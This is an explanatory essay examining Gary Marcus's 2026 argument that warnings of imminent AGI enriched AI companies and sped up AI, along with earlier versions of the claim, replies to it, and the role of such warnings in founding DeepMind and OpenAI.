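# Gary Marcus's argument that warnings of imminent AGI sped up AI

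## What Gary Marcus argued in 2026

For years, some people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic have warned that it is close and asked the world to slow it down. In early March 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that they had sped it up instead. His essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, compares them to footballers who put the ball into their own net. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Marcus wrote that by announcing it was nearly here, they had made AI companies rich and made governments covet the technology. If this backfire claim is right, anyone who believes the danger is real faces an awkward choice about whether to speak up, because doing so can make it worse.

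### A sceptic who wants regulation

Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. In *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), the podcaster Liron Shapira introduced him as the founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. The two then argued over whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is nearer 50% or below 1%. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for *Communications of the ACM*, Hoffmann described him as one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI.

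Marcus's scepticism dates back to at least 2012, when he wrote in *The New Yorker* about deep learning, the technique on which today's systems rest, that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He was still showing the line on his slides in 2023. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk to a bet over his forecast of AGI by 2029. When Musk later predicted AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million.

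Marcus also wants governments to regulate the industry. In April 2023 he called for a global nonprofit organisation to regulate AI in *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (Marcus, 2023). A month later he testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and asked for a national or international agency, as Jammot reported in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). He signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful models, but not the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed it, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He was still calling for regulation in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), broadcast on 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI. Marcus ends the March essay by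 saying that he is not a "doomer" but thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even 10 to 20 years would not be long. His disagreement is therefore partly with people who also want rules, over how they have tried to get them.

People on all sides use the main terms loosely. *When is AGI coming?* (Keegan and Molla, 2025) gives both OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Musk's, AI smarter than the smartest human. A very good automated office worker might meet OpenAI's definition but fall far short of Musk's, so two people can agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Marcus thinks the danger becomes worth discussing only when machines can outcompete human scientists and technologists.

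Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are trained on very large amounts of text. A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction, though many people given the label resent it. Salon (2024) described the doomer narrative as the story of an arms race to build AGI, driven by a few extremely powerful companies. Believing in short timelines, meaning that AGI will arrive within a few years, is separate. Someone can dread AGI but expect it to take fifty years. Marcus's title refers to people who hold both beliefs, though his text is not always limited to them.

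### The March essay

Marcus had already drafted the argument in the summer of 2025, in a long essay with a working title like "doomers' own goal" that he never posted. He built it around a tweet by Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. Marcus calls the tweet absurd. He allows that it may not represent all doomers but says he had heard the same from many of them. He is objecting to a forecast, since his next sentence dismisses "these projections" as far off the mark. In a passage he kept from the draft, he says that timelines of two to three years fail the sniff test, and backs this with a dozen points about the shortcomings of LLMs. Such timelines were being discussed that summer. In June, on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), he debated the forecaster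 Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted AGI by 2028.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain military purposes, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned against the company. The newsletter writer Casey Mock published an essay partly blaming "three years of doomer propaganda". Marcus responded the same day, expressing considerable chagrin that he had not spoken up sooner.

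Marcus begins by arguing that doomers gave LLM companies free advertising by proclaiming that LLMs would soon change the world. He describes them as "nominally independent" of the industry and says they had a lot of influence in Washington. Their apparent independence would help because people discount a company's boasts about its own product, but are less likely to discount a critic who calls the same product powerful enough to end the world.

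According to Marcus, the publicity then made the companies "tremendously wealthy" on a promise of AGI that they had yet to keep. He says the biggest consequence of the campaign is that the makers of generative AI now have far more power than they deserve.

Marcus argued that the hype also influenced officials. He wrote that the White House came to see LLMs as critical to the nation's survival, and that governments wanted the technology so much that they took it "by force", his phrase for the Pentagon's conduct. He said Hegseth was aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. He also warned that governments had started to use unreliable systems in war, where an error could escalate a conflict and thousands or millions of people might die needlessly. This warning depends on LLMs actually being unreliable, whereas his claims about investment and official interest require only that people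 believe LLMs work well.

Marcus also says that melodrama about the future draws attention away from harms LLMs already cause, such as cybercrime, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfake pornography. By October, Marcus (2026) had added phishing scams, surveillance and a deluge of hacks to the list in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* He adds that people who have heard too many false alarms may ignore a true one, like the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf".

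Neither complaint is about speed, so someone could accept both and still deny that warnings sped up AI at all. The fable is also hard to reconcile with what comes before it. Officials who seize a technology because they believe the alarm are still listening, unlike the villagers in the fable. Some people could believe the warnings while others ignore them, or the same people could do each in different years, but evidence for one reaction counts slightly against the other.

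The argument also doesn't show that money led to faster progress. Marcus opens by saying that doomers wanted to slow AI and "have only accelerated it", but most of what he then describes is wealth, power and use. Money speeds up AI only if it leads to progress, and Marcus has doubts about that. He told Hoffmann that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". On his own view, the billions may have spread LLMs faster and further without bringing AGI much closer. The charge is more serious for the people he is criticising, many of whom think LLMs could lead to AGI. If they are right, extra money for LLM companies shortens the time left to prepare. Marcus also expects the United States and China to have their own LLMs "no matter what", so warnings could affect only when that happens and perhaps who owns the LLMs.

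Marcus asserts most of these steps with very little documentation. In his own text he names no investor who put in money because of a warning, and quotes no official who mentions one. He relies on Mock, the order of events and the plausibility of the mechanism. He appropriately hedges his conclusion, writing that if the loudest doomers had not oversold generative AI, "we might not be here", or there might have been more time to prepare. He could still be right, and a short polemic written in a day is unlikely to include much documentation.

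### The September essay

Six months later, Marcus repeated and expanded the charge. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had suddenly become famous for a thread of online posts, had told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. On 10 September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told Cooper and everyone else not to worry about that particular scenario.

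Marcus is kinder to Coxon than the title suggests, defending him against attacks on his character and treating his posts as useful testimony about what people inside the two companies think. He also cites Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marcus said that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but had given a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of how the labs reason. So he accepts that at least some insiders mean what they say, but he objects to the consequences of their warnings, which can sell a product whether or not they are sincere.

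Marcus now argues that "the net effect of the last decade" of doomer talk has been to make the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and so to help concentrate power dangerously. Each time doomers scream that AI will kill everyone, he says, "VCs toss in billions more" (VCs are venture capitalists). He thinks the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic could turn out to be one of humanity's worst mistakes, and that doomers "played a big role" in it. He estimates that doomers have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, and complains that the safety research they sponsored has produced no "demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem". He lists two bestselling books, Coxon's thread and the 2023 pause letter, which he himself signed, as examples of how good doomers are at publicity.

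Marcus also questions the argument that AI will cause human extinction. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon, though he presumes that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, will come eventually. Even if machines had both the motive and the ability, he says, someone would still have to show how the two lead to the death of every person. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he finds it weak on that step.

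In March, Marcus criticised people for overselling LLMs and saying that AGI was a few years off. By September he was criticising talk of extinction, which could include someone who expected AGI in 2060 and feared it. The period grew from the three years in Mock's complaint to a decade, which covers all of Anthropic's existence and nearly all of OpenAI's. Venture capitalists replaced the Pentagon as those acting on the warnings. Marcus also hedged less, going from "perhaps in part" to every time. When he states the September charge, he refers to wealth and power and no longer uses the word "accelerated".

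Marcus's claim that warnings bring in new venture funding every time is easy to test against a downturn. By 13 November, after an autumn of loud warnings, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the numbers looked like a bubble popping, with Anthropic's perceived valuation down 25% in a matter of weeks. He admitted that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. A fall in valuations does not refute a claim about new venture funding, but his account of where the money had come from is more damaging to that claim. He wrote that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had been acting like "everybody's banker", propping up other AI firms with enormous bets. A chipmaker has reasons to finance the firms that buy its chips that have nothing to do with doomers.

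### Campaigners, forecasters and company chiefs

The people who say AGI is coming soon are more varied than Marcus suggests when he writes about doomers as one group. PauseAI is a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Its *Timelines to AGI* concedes that past expert predictions were too optimistic but still concludes that models with dangerous capabilities could be very close. Kokotajlo, a forecaster, based his 2028 date on trends in computing power. Altman runs a company that needs capital. In September 2025, while OpenAI and its partners were building an 800-acre data centre complex in Texas, he said that within another couple of years AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, which he was inclined to call superintelligence (Fortune, 2025).

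These groups disagree with one another. According to Gizmodo, an expert forecasting panel gave only a 23% chance to the rapid progress that technology leaders describe. A prediction of imminent AGI is also not necessarily a warning. When Musk forecast AGI by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus complained that he was too optimistic. In a later article, which Futurism summarised, Marcus attributed much of the fear about AI and jobs to propaganda from the industry.

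All this makes it hard to tell how much the warnings contributed. An investor who has heard a chief executive's pitch has already heard from someone with shares to sell that AGI is near. A campaigner who then repeats the claim as a warning may add a lot to the investor's enthusiasm, or nothing. Marcus's mechanism applies to anyone who makes LLMs sound momentous, and the companies had far larger advertising budgets than their critics.

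The people who warn about AI and the people who build it also overlap. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued in October against the theory that AI companies warn of catastrophe to raise their share prices. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points out that the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. This is a strong reply to anyone who suspects a plot, but it does little against Marcus, who already grants that the warnings are sincere. The point about company leaders may even help him, because there is an unusually close link between warning about AI and building it when the same person does first one and then the other.

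### What would count as evidence

Marcus treats the failure of the forecasts as part of the case against the forecasters, but a forecast can attract money or have no effect whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy matters indirectly. If LLMs were as weak as Marcus said in 2025, something other than the product must have made investors and generals enthusiastic, and doomers are a plausible source. If LLMs were becoming very capable, anyone who used them could have grown enthusiastic without the doomers' warnings.

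To show that a particular warning backfired, someone has to answer four questions:

- Who warned, and of what?
- Who then acted, and how?
- What documents, testimony or timing tie the act to the warning?
- What would have happened if nobody had given the warning? (This is the counterfactual.)

To support his claim about venture capitalists, Marcus would need to name a warning, such as Coxon's thread, and a fund that invested afterwards. An internal memo in which the fund's partners treated the risk of extinction as a sign of a valuable product would be strong evidence of a connection. A partner's recollection years later would be weaker. Timing alone proves little, because in a boom investment would follow the warnings even if they had no effect. It would be even harder to show that the fund wouldn't have invested without the warning, since partners who had already seen the company's sales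 figures might have invested on the same day and at the same price.

Even answering all four questions about a case shows only that a warning sped AI up. Warnings can also slow AI down by prompting a law, a pause or a decision not to build something. Their net effect is the time by which they brought AI forward minus the time by which they delayed it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any warnings AI would have reached a certain level of ability in January 2030. The warnings attract investors, whose money brings the date forward by eight months, but they also lead to safety rules that delay it by three. AI then reaches that level five months earlier, in August 2029. If the rules instead delay it by eleven months, AI gets there three months later, in April 2030. The backfire claim is true in both cases, since the investors' money brought the date forward by eight months. But with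 the stricter rules, the warnings slowed AI overall, and the people who gave them got some of what they wanted.

In real life, people can observe only when the AI arrives, and they have to argue about the eight months, the eleven months and the January date. Marcus uses "net effect" to mean the companies' wealth and power. To express that effect in months, he would have to show how much sooner the money made AI arrive.

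## Earlier versions of the argument and the replies to them

Others made this argument before Marcus. In 2023, *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* compared the spread of AI alarm to that of a parasite. It was posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed catastrophic AI since about 2009. *Toxoplasma* passes back and forth between cats and rodents, and Scott Alexander had earlier used it as a metaphor for political quarrels in which each side's anger feeds the other's. The post suggested that fear of AI and progress in AI might feed each other too, with alarm drawing talent and money into the field and each advance then bringing more attention to the alarm.

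The author offered seven pieces of evidence, several of them only guesses about how people might react. Engineers who hear about doom might find the work irresistible, or decide that it is inevitable, and join in. Funders might see a huge opportunity. Two of the seven had already happened. Altman had tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". And Yudkowsky, after many years of writing about doom, got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only once AI had advanced significantly. His late fame suggests that progress in AI helps spread the alarm, which is the less controversial half of the loop. For the other half, that alarm speeds up AI, the author had only the tweet and some plausible guesses, and admitted not being fully confident that the evidence was enough.

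The author also pointed out that the loop could exist whether or not AI threatens humanity. One commenter showed why with an imaginary conversation in which somebody warns that a machine smarter than humans could kill everyone, and the listener sees a business opportunity because such a powerful machine could also make its owners billionaires. Even an accurate warning can therefore encourage people to build the machine.

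### Investors who were also worried

In June 2024, the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres made a broader accusation in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, writing that no group had done more than the doomers to speed up the race to AGI and that without them there would probably be no race. Much of Torres's evidence concerns money and careers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has called AGI by far the biggest risk of the century, yet he invested early in DeepMind and led a funding round for Anthropic. Torres cites Noam Chomsky's remark that the easy way to reduce terror is to stop participating in it, and thinks worried investors should likewise stop participating in the AGI race.

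Torres also explains why they didn't. Many doomers believed that somebody would eventually build AGI, and they thought highly enough of their own intelligence and rationality to want to build it themselves.

But investing in a company is different from warning about its product. DeepMind would have received the same money from Tallinn if he had never spoken publicly about extinction. Torres's examples of investment therefore support a claim about participating in AI development, and someone who accepted that claim could stop funding AI companies and keep warning about AI. Torres comes closer to Marcus's argument when describing how Yudkowsky's writing and conferences interested people in AGI who went on to build it.

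Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* treats the alarm as marketing, and quotes someone asking what could appeal more to future employees and investors than a machine that can become superintelligent. It criticizes independent campaigners more harshly than it does Altman, on the grounds that he at least has real products to advertise while they have made panic their product. Marcus also talks about free publicity, but his argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

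### Landau-Taylor's "own goals"

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), a former member of the movement he was criticising, made the fullest version of the argument before Marcus's. He accused the movement of "a series of own goals" in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in *Palladium* magazine on 31 January 2025, about thirteen months before Marcus used the same metaphor in a title. By "doomers" he mainly means two overlapping groups: the Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, and the effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

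Landau-Taylor compares the AI campaigners to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to coal plants being built. The comparison is slightly off, because the harm in his nuclear example came from what was built instead of reactors, whereas he says the AI campaigners got more of what they opposed. They told software entrepreneurs that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, and some of the entrepreneurs set out to build it.

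Landau-Taylor says he was one of many who predicted that the warnings would speed up AI research. In 2013, as the campaign to raise awareness of AGI was taking off, he asked two leading Rationalists why they expected it to help, since it might inspire people to work on AGI faster. One was then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation Yudkowsky had founded. According to Landau-Taylor, both already knew the argument and agreed it was entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse. Neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risks, or seemed to him especially interested in the question.

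This is one participant's memory of private conversations twelve years earlier, and he told it to support his argument. It also concerns what the leaders foresaw, which isn't evidence that the campaign sped anything up. He concedes that he and the people he spoke to had imagined a contest with foreign projects, like the Space Race, but that American companies competed for profit instead. He calls this the only flaw in the argument, which had been too grandiose. The flaw is significant, because companies compete for profit without anyone warning them about extinction.

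Landau-Taylor then predicts that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government will develop AI for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He says it has done the same with every powerful new technology whose importance it recognised in the past hundred years. He expects the work to move from companies to the state, most likely to the military, and many of the same researchers to move with it and go on "mouthing platitudes about 'safety'".

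He doesn't go through the hundred years of cases. Atomic energy fits well, but the government also licensed and inspected civilian reactors while it was building bombs, so a state can develop a technology and restrict it at the same time. The United States also gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but only after running it for more than 25 years. The prediction also requires officials to take charge of research. If the Pentagon only bought AI from companies, or quarrelled with one over the terms, the prediction would be only partly fulfilled.

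Some people in the movement had shared his fear, and say this was why they mostly stayed away from governments until 2022 or 2023. One of them now regrets it, and suspects that military officers, who are used to thinking about adversaries, would have taken the danger more seriously than Silicon Valley did. If so, trying to avoid one kind of backfire caused another, because it left the warnings with the people most likely to start a company. Another reader of the essay thought that government attention would help safety more than speed. This reader estimated that the world was spending $200 billion on making AI more capable and only $0.1 billion on making it safe, so safety spending had far more room to grow. But a government can also speed up AI without spending much, for instance by making it easier to build data centres and power stations.

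### Where Landau-Taylor and Marcus disagree

The two critics reach much the same verdict from conflicting premises. Marcus rejects timelines of two or three years because of specific weaknesses in LLMs. Landau-Taylor thinks nobody has a sound argument for any date, so a confident forecast of twenty years would be as unfounded as one of three. He also says that the movement's sharpest thinkers, including Yudkowsky, are not strongly committed to short timelines. He compares them to the Apostles, who said that Christ might return any day, while their followers confidently expected it in their own lifetimes.

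Marcus blames the doomers for overselling LLMs and the nearness of AGI, so on his account calmer forecasts would have done less damage. On Landau-Taylor's account, the damage came from persuading ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, so someone who made that case without giving a date could have inspired a founder just as well.

Landau-Taylor and Marcus also disagree about what the warnings produced. Landau-Taylor credits the entrepreneurs with the greatest AI breakthroughs of his lifetime, so his version is about technical progress, while Marcus's is mostly about wealth and power.

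Marcus and Landau-Taylor differ even more in their politics. Marcus wants regulation and more time to prepare. Landau-Taylor calls AI regulation "weaponized" and doubts that more time would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse. He says an Eisenhower administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. Delaying AGI from 2027 to 2032 could therefore mean that less competent institutions handle it. If he believed AGI was coming during the current decline, he would want it sooner. He would rather people worked on improving institutions in general, which would be useful whenever AGI arrived.

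Landau-Taylor is judging the doomers by their own aims when he calls the acceleration an own goal. He isn't sure that it would be bad for AGI to arrive sooner.

### Whether profit would have been enough

The most common reply is that companies would have pursued AI for the money anyway. DirectedEvolution, a commenter on the Toxoplasma post, pointed to the profit motive, and others agreed. One wrote that if AGI is possible, market forces will produce it sooner or later. Another doubted that OpenAI's work had been pivotal, compared with what would have happened without the company.

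This point is much more convincing for recent years than for early ones. An investor in 2023 could try ChatGPT and see the demand for it. In 2010, when DeepMind was seeking its first funding, there was no such product, and few investors took AGI seriously. The commenter who credited DirectedEvolution with the point accepted this, calling the mechanism "at least a relevant gear historically". Saying "sooner or later" also concedes a lot, because the backfire claim is about timing.

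Torres says many doomers helped build AI because they believed someone else would if they didn't. Defenders of the warnings now rely on the same belief, and if enough people act on it, they help make it true.

Several people sympathetic to the movement conceded the historical point. One commenter on the Toxoplasma post thought something close to its claim was true, found this worrying, and said OpenAI owed its existence partly to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. Another believed that OpenAI had sped up progress but asked whether anything else had happened on that scale. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* wrote that the safety movement had clearly achieved the opposite of its goals by sparking an AI arms race.

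These admissions carry some weight because they come from people with reason to resist the charge. But the charge is also flattering, since setting off the AI boom, even by accident, would make their movement important. Its members may overestimate their influence for the same reasons that any group does. Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky may also overstate Yudkowsky's influence. Torres quotes it as support but says Altman was "partly trolling", and Altman joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

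### Warning without describing the danger

Another commenter under the Toxoplasma post asked, in stronger language, what people were supposed to do. Warning that AI could kill everyone makes things worse if the world responds by building it faster. But if people keep quiet, companies will build it anyway, perhaps a little later, and nobody will have prepared. The only other approach the commenter could think of was to discourage investors by dismissing AI as empty hype, which the commenter called a transparent lie. The commenter thought many artists were getting nowhere by describing AI as both a threat to their jobs and laughably incompetent.

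Nobody can warn of a danger without describing it, but people can choose whom they tell and how much they claim. In 2013 Landau-Taylor was questioning a campaign to raise awareness, which someone could oppose while still wanting researchers to discuss the problem among themselves. Marcus doesn't ask for silence either, but wants people to prepare for future AI from "a realistic assessment of the present", and he thinks it is honest to call much of the present technology hype. His advice works only if he is right about the technology, because if LLMs are advancing quickly, an accurate description of them will attract investors too.

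A different commenter granted that warnings might speed AI up but defended them anyway, asking whether people would prefer AGI to arrive with no warning. This defence is stronger than it first appears, because a warning that brought AGI forward by a year could still leave humanity safer if it persuaded AGI's builders to take far more care. Such a warning would count as a failure if judged only by its effect on when AGI arrives.

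### Einstein in 1905 and in 1939

One participant in the same discussion objected to assigning blame at all. The commenter wrote that nobody should blame Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity for Hiroshima, or even blame his letter to President Roosevelt without considering how history might otherwise have gone. Without military control, for example, Enrico Fermi might have published his work on graphite reactors. That would have been useful to German scientists, who had wrongly concluded that graphite wouldn't work and were relying on scarce heavy water.

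Einstein's August 1939 letter to Roosevelt is a much closer match for the warnings about AI than his 1905 paper, in which he was describing physics and not warning anyone. In the letter, he warned that the Nazis might be developing nuclear weapons, as Lipscombe (2019) recounts in *The Lesson of Einstein's Warning to FDR on Nuclear Weapons*. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compares the episode with AI today and says the letter led to the Manhattan Project. In this case a government heard about a frightening technology and built it, as Landau-Taylor would predict.

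The comparison is imperfect. Einstein and his fellow physicist Leo Szilard wanted the government to act before Germany did, whereas most of the people Landau-Taylor criticises want AI to slow down. The letter may also have mattered less than its fame suggests, because Roosevelt didn't approve a full atomic programme until October 1941, more than two years later, when much of the world was at war.

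The comparison is mainly about blame, but the backfire claim requires only that the warnings sped up AI, and a person can cause something without being at fault for it. The commenter's point about the graphite is more useful because it shows how hard it is to know what would have happened without a warning, even eighty years later with the archives open.

### What delay is for

Landau-Taylor complains that people who want to slow AI never explain why going slower would lead to better decisions. He allows one exception, Yudkowsky's plan to halt AI until humans have found ways to make themselves much more intelligent, but considers it wildly impractical. Several readers of his essay said that he had misunderstood the purpose of slowing down. They wanted more time for technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They argued that technical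 knowledge tends to accumulate, while governments can get better or worse over a decade.

Others doubt that such research can get far ahead of the systems it studies. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that "alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable", because many advances in controlling a model also make it more useful, and that alignment research may not flourish while other AI research is on hold. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related objection among the reasons people give against slowing down: safety work may go best just before someone builds a dangerous system, when researchers have something similar to study.

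If that is right, some months are worth much more than others. One participant in these debates guessed that an extra year with fairly advanced AI would be worth perhaps ten times as much to safety researchers as an extra year before it. On that guess, if early warnings sped AI up by two years in the 2010s, researchers lost less than they would gain from a six-month delay near the dangerous point, so comparing the two by length alone would give the wrong answer.

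This reply defends the goal of slowing AI but doesn't show that warnings achieve it. It also makes any time lost a more serious harm, because it holds that extra time would be useful. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum conceded that the movement started an arms race but still defended slower development, arguing that a dangerous technology would probably do some lesser damage first and that people would need time to learn from it.

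### Groups that don't want a pause

Landau-Taylor's critics also said that he had exaggerated how many AI policy organisations want a pause. One reader said that most have other aims, such as making companies disclose more about their work, directing money to safety research, preparing for international agreements and slowing China's progress. Landau-Taylor anticipates some of this, writing that most of the coalition considers a pause desirable but impractical, and that its members disagree vehemently about policy. One faction favours export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while another wants a treaty.

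The correction is fair, but it doesn't make his prediction less likely. Telling officials that AI needs disclosure rules still tells them that it is important. And campaigners who ask US officials to slow China down encourage them to see AI as a race, which gives them a reason to go faster at home.

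## The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when almost nobody respectable would discuss AGI, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". If warnings ever drew people into building AI who would otherwise have stayed out, DeepMind and OpenAI are the most likely cases, because both began years before ChatGPT.

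Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), a newsletter item that reproduced the tweet, treated it as part of a public quarrel. Altman must have known that Yudkowsky would hate the compliment. But he had a reason for his remark about the Nobel Peace Prize, because he thought the world would probably be safest if AGI came soon and then improved gradually. Someone who believes that can sincerely thank Yudkowsky for speeding AI up. Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky with a claim that Altman thought was broadly true. Nobody can check whether Yudkowsky sped AI up "more than anyone else". Yudkowsky said in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence on Altman came through Yudkowsky's writing or through other people. The remarks about DeepMind and OpenAI are more specific, and other people have described both events.

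### DeepMind's first large investor

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, became interested in superintelligence after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk in 2000, according to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. But Yudkowsky was still promoting superintelligence then. MIRI, the institute he co-founded that year, says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Yudkowsky realised in 2001 that such a machine would not necessarily be friendly, and in 2003 that this problem would be hard, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Soares. A critic can still hold Yudkowsky responsible for Legg's interest, but it began before Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence, so it is not an example of a warning backfiring.

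Legg did come to share the fear. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, followed closely by an engineered pathogen. By then he and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, had been running DeepMind in London for about a year.

They found their first large investor through Yudkowsky. MIRI organised the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other futuristic subjects. At the time of the 2010 summit, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who had already donated to MIRI. Thiel put $2.25 million into DeepMind, according to Hagey. A profile of Yudkowsky in DT Next also credits him with the introduction and says Google owes him some of its success in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares list the introduction among the effects of MIRI's work that they now regard with "ambivalence or regret".

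So the people who made the introduction admit to it, against their own interest. It is less clear what the introduction shows about the effect of warnings. Neither Hagey nor Yudkowsky and Soares report that Thiel invested because somebody told him AGI might cause extinction. He met two scientists through an organisation he already supported, and backed their plan to build AGI. MIRI's warnings, along with its earlier enthusiasm, had brought together researchers and rich people interested in AGI, and some of them did business with each other. If MIRI had held the conference without warning of the danger, Thiel might well have invested the same sum.

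Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for several hundred million dollars. The purchase alarmed Elon Musk, who had been an early investor himself.

### Fear of Google

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence*, published that summer, that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than they are and could go extinct as a result. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and also recommended Bostrom's book.

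Bostrom didn't claim that AGI was close. Experts in the surveys he reported gave even odds of human-level AI by around 2040, so Marcus's complaint about forecasts of AGI within two or three years doesn't apply to him. Landau-Taylor's version of the argument fits better because it doesn't depend on dates.

At first the alarm led to caution. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers from companies and universities met people worried about the long-term risks. Musk attended, and later that month he promised $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Altman called Yudkowsky critical to the founding of OpenAI, but Yudkowsky thought the founding was a disaster. He has since said that OpenAI's launch destroyed "a nascent spirit of cooperation".

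On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

This email, which became public after Musk sued OpenAI, is better evidence than Altman's tweet because Altman wrote it privately, before his dispute with Musk, and explained his reasoning. He took the danger seriously enough to consider stopping AI, but he gave up on that idea in one line and turned to building it. In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the project. He also proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed to everything. Emails that OpenAI later published include Altman's plan for bylaws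 requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015. That morning Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone he had recruited, and he asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Two months after the announcement, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

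### What Musk and Altman said under oath

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the lab's charitable purpose by turning it into a business. It reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that on the first day of testimony Musk said OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as the AI survived. He said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source nonprofit.

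Musk described his motives in several other ways during three days on the stand. In testimony quoted in SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he said that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" and that he wanted a counterpoint to it. Michigan Public (2026) noted that Google was then leading the field through DeepMind. He also claimed to have met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* reported that he concentrated harder on AI after neither Obama nor Google dealt with the risks. On this account, OpenAI was partly a response to the failure of his warning.

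Two weeks later, Altman testified that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

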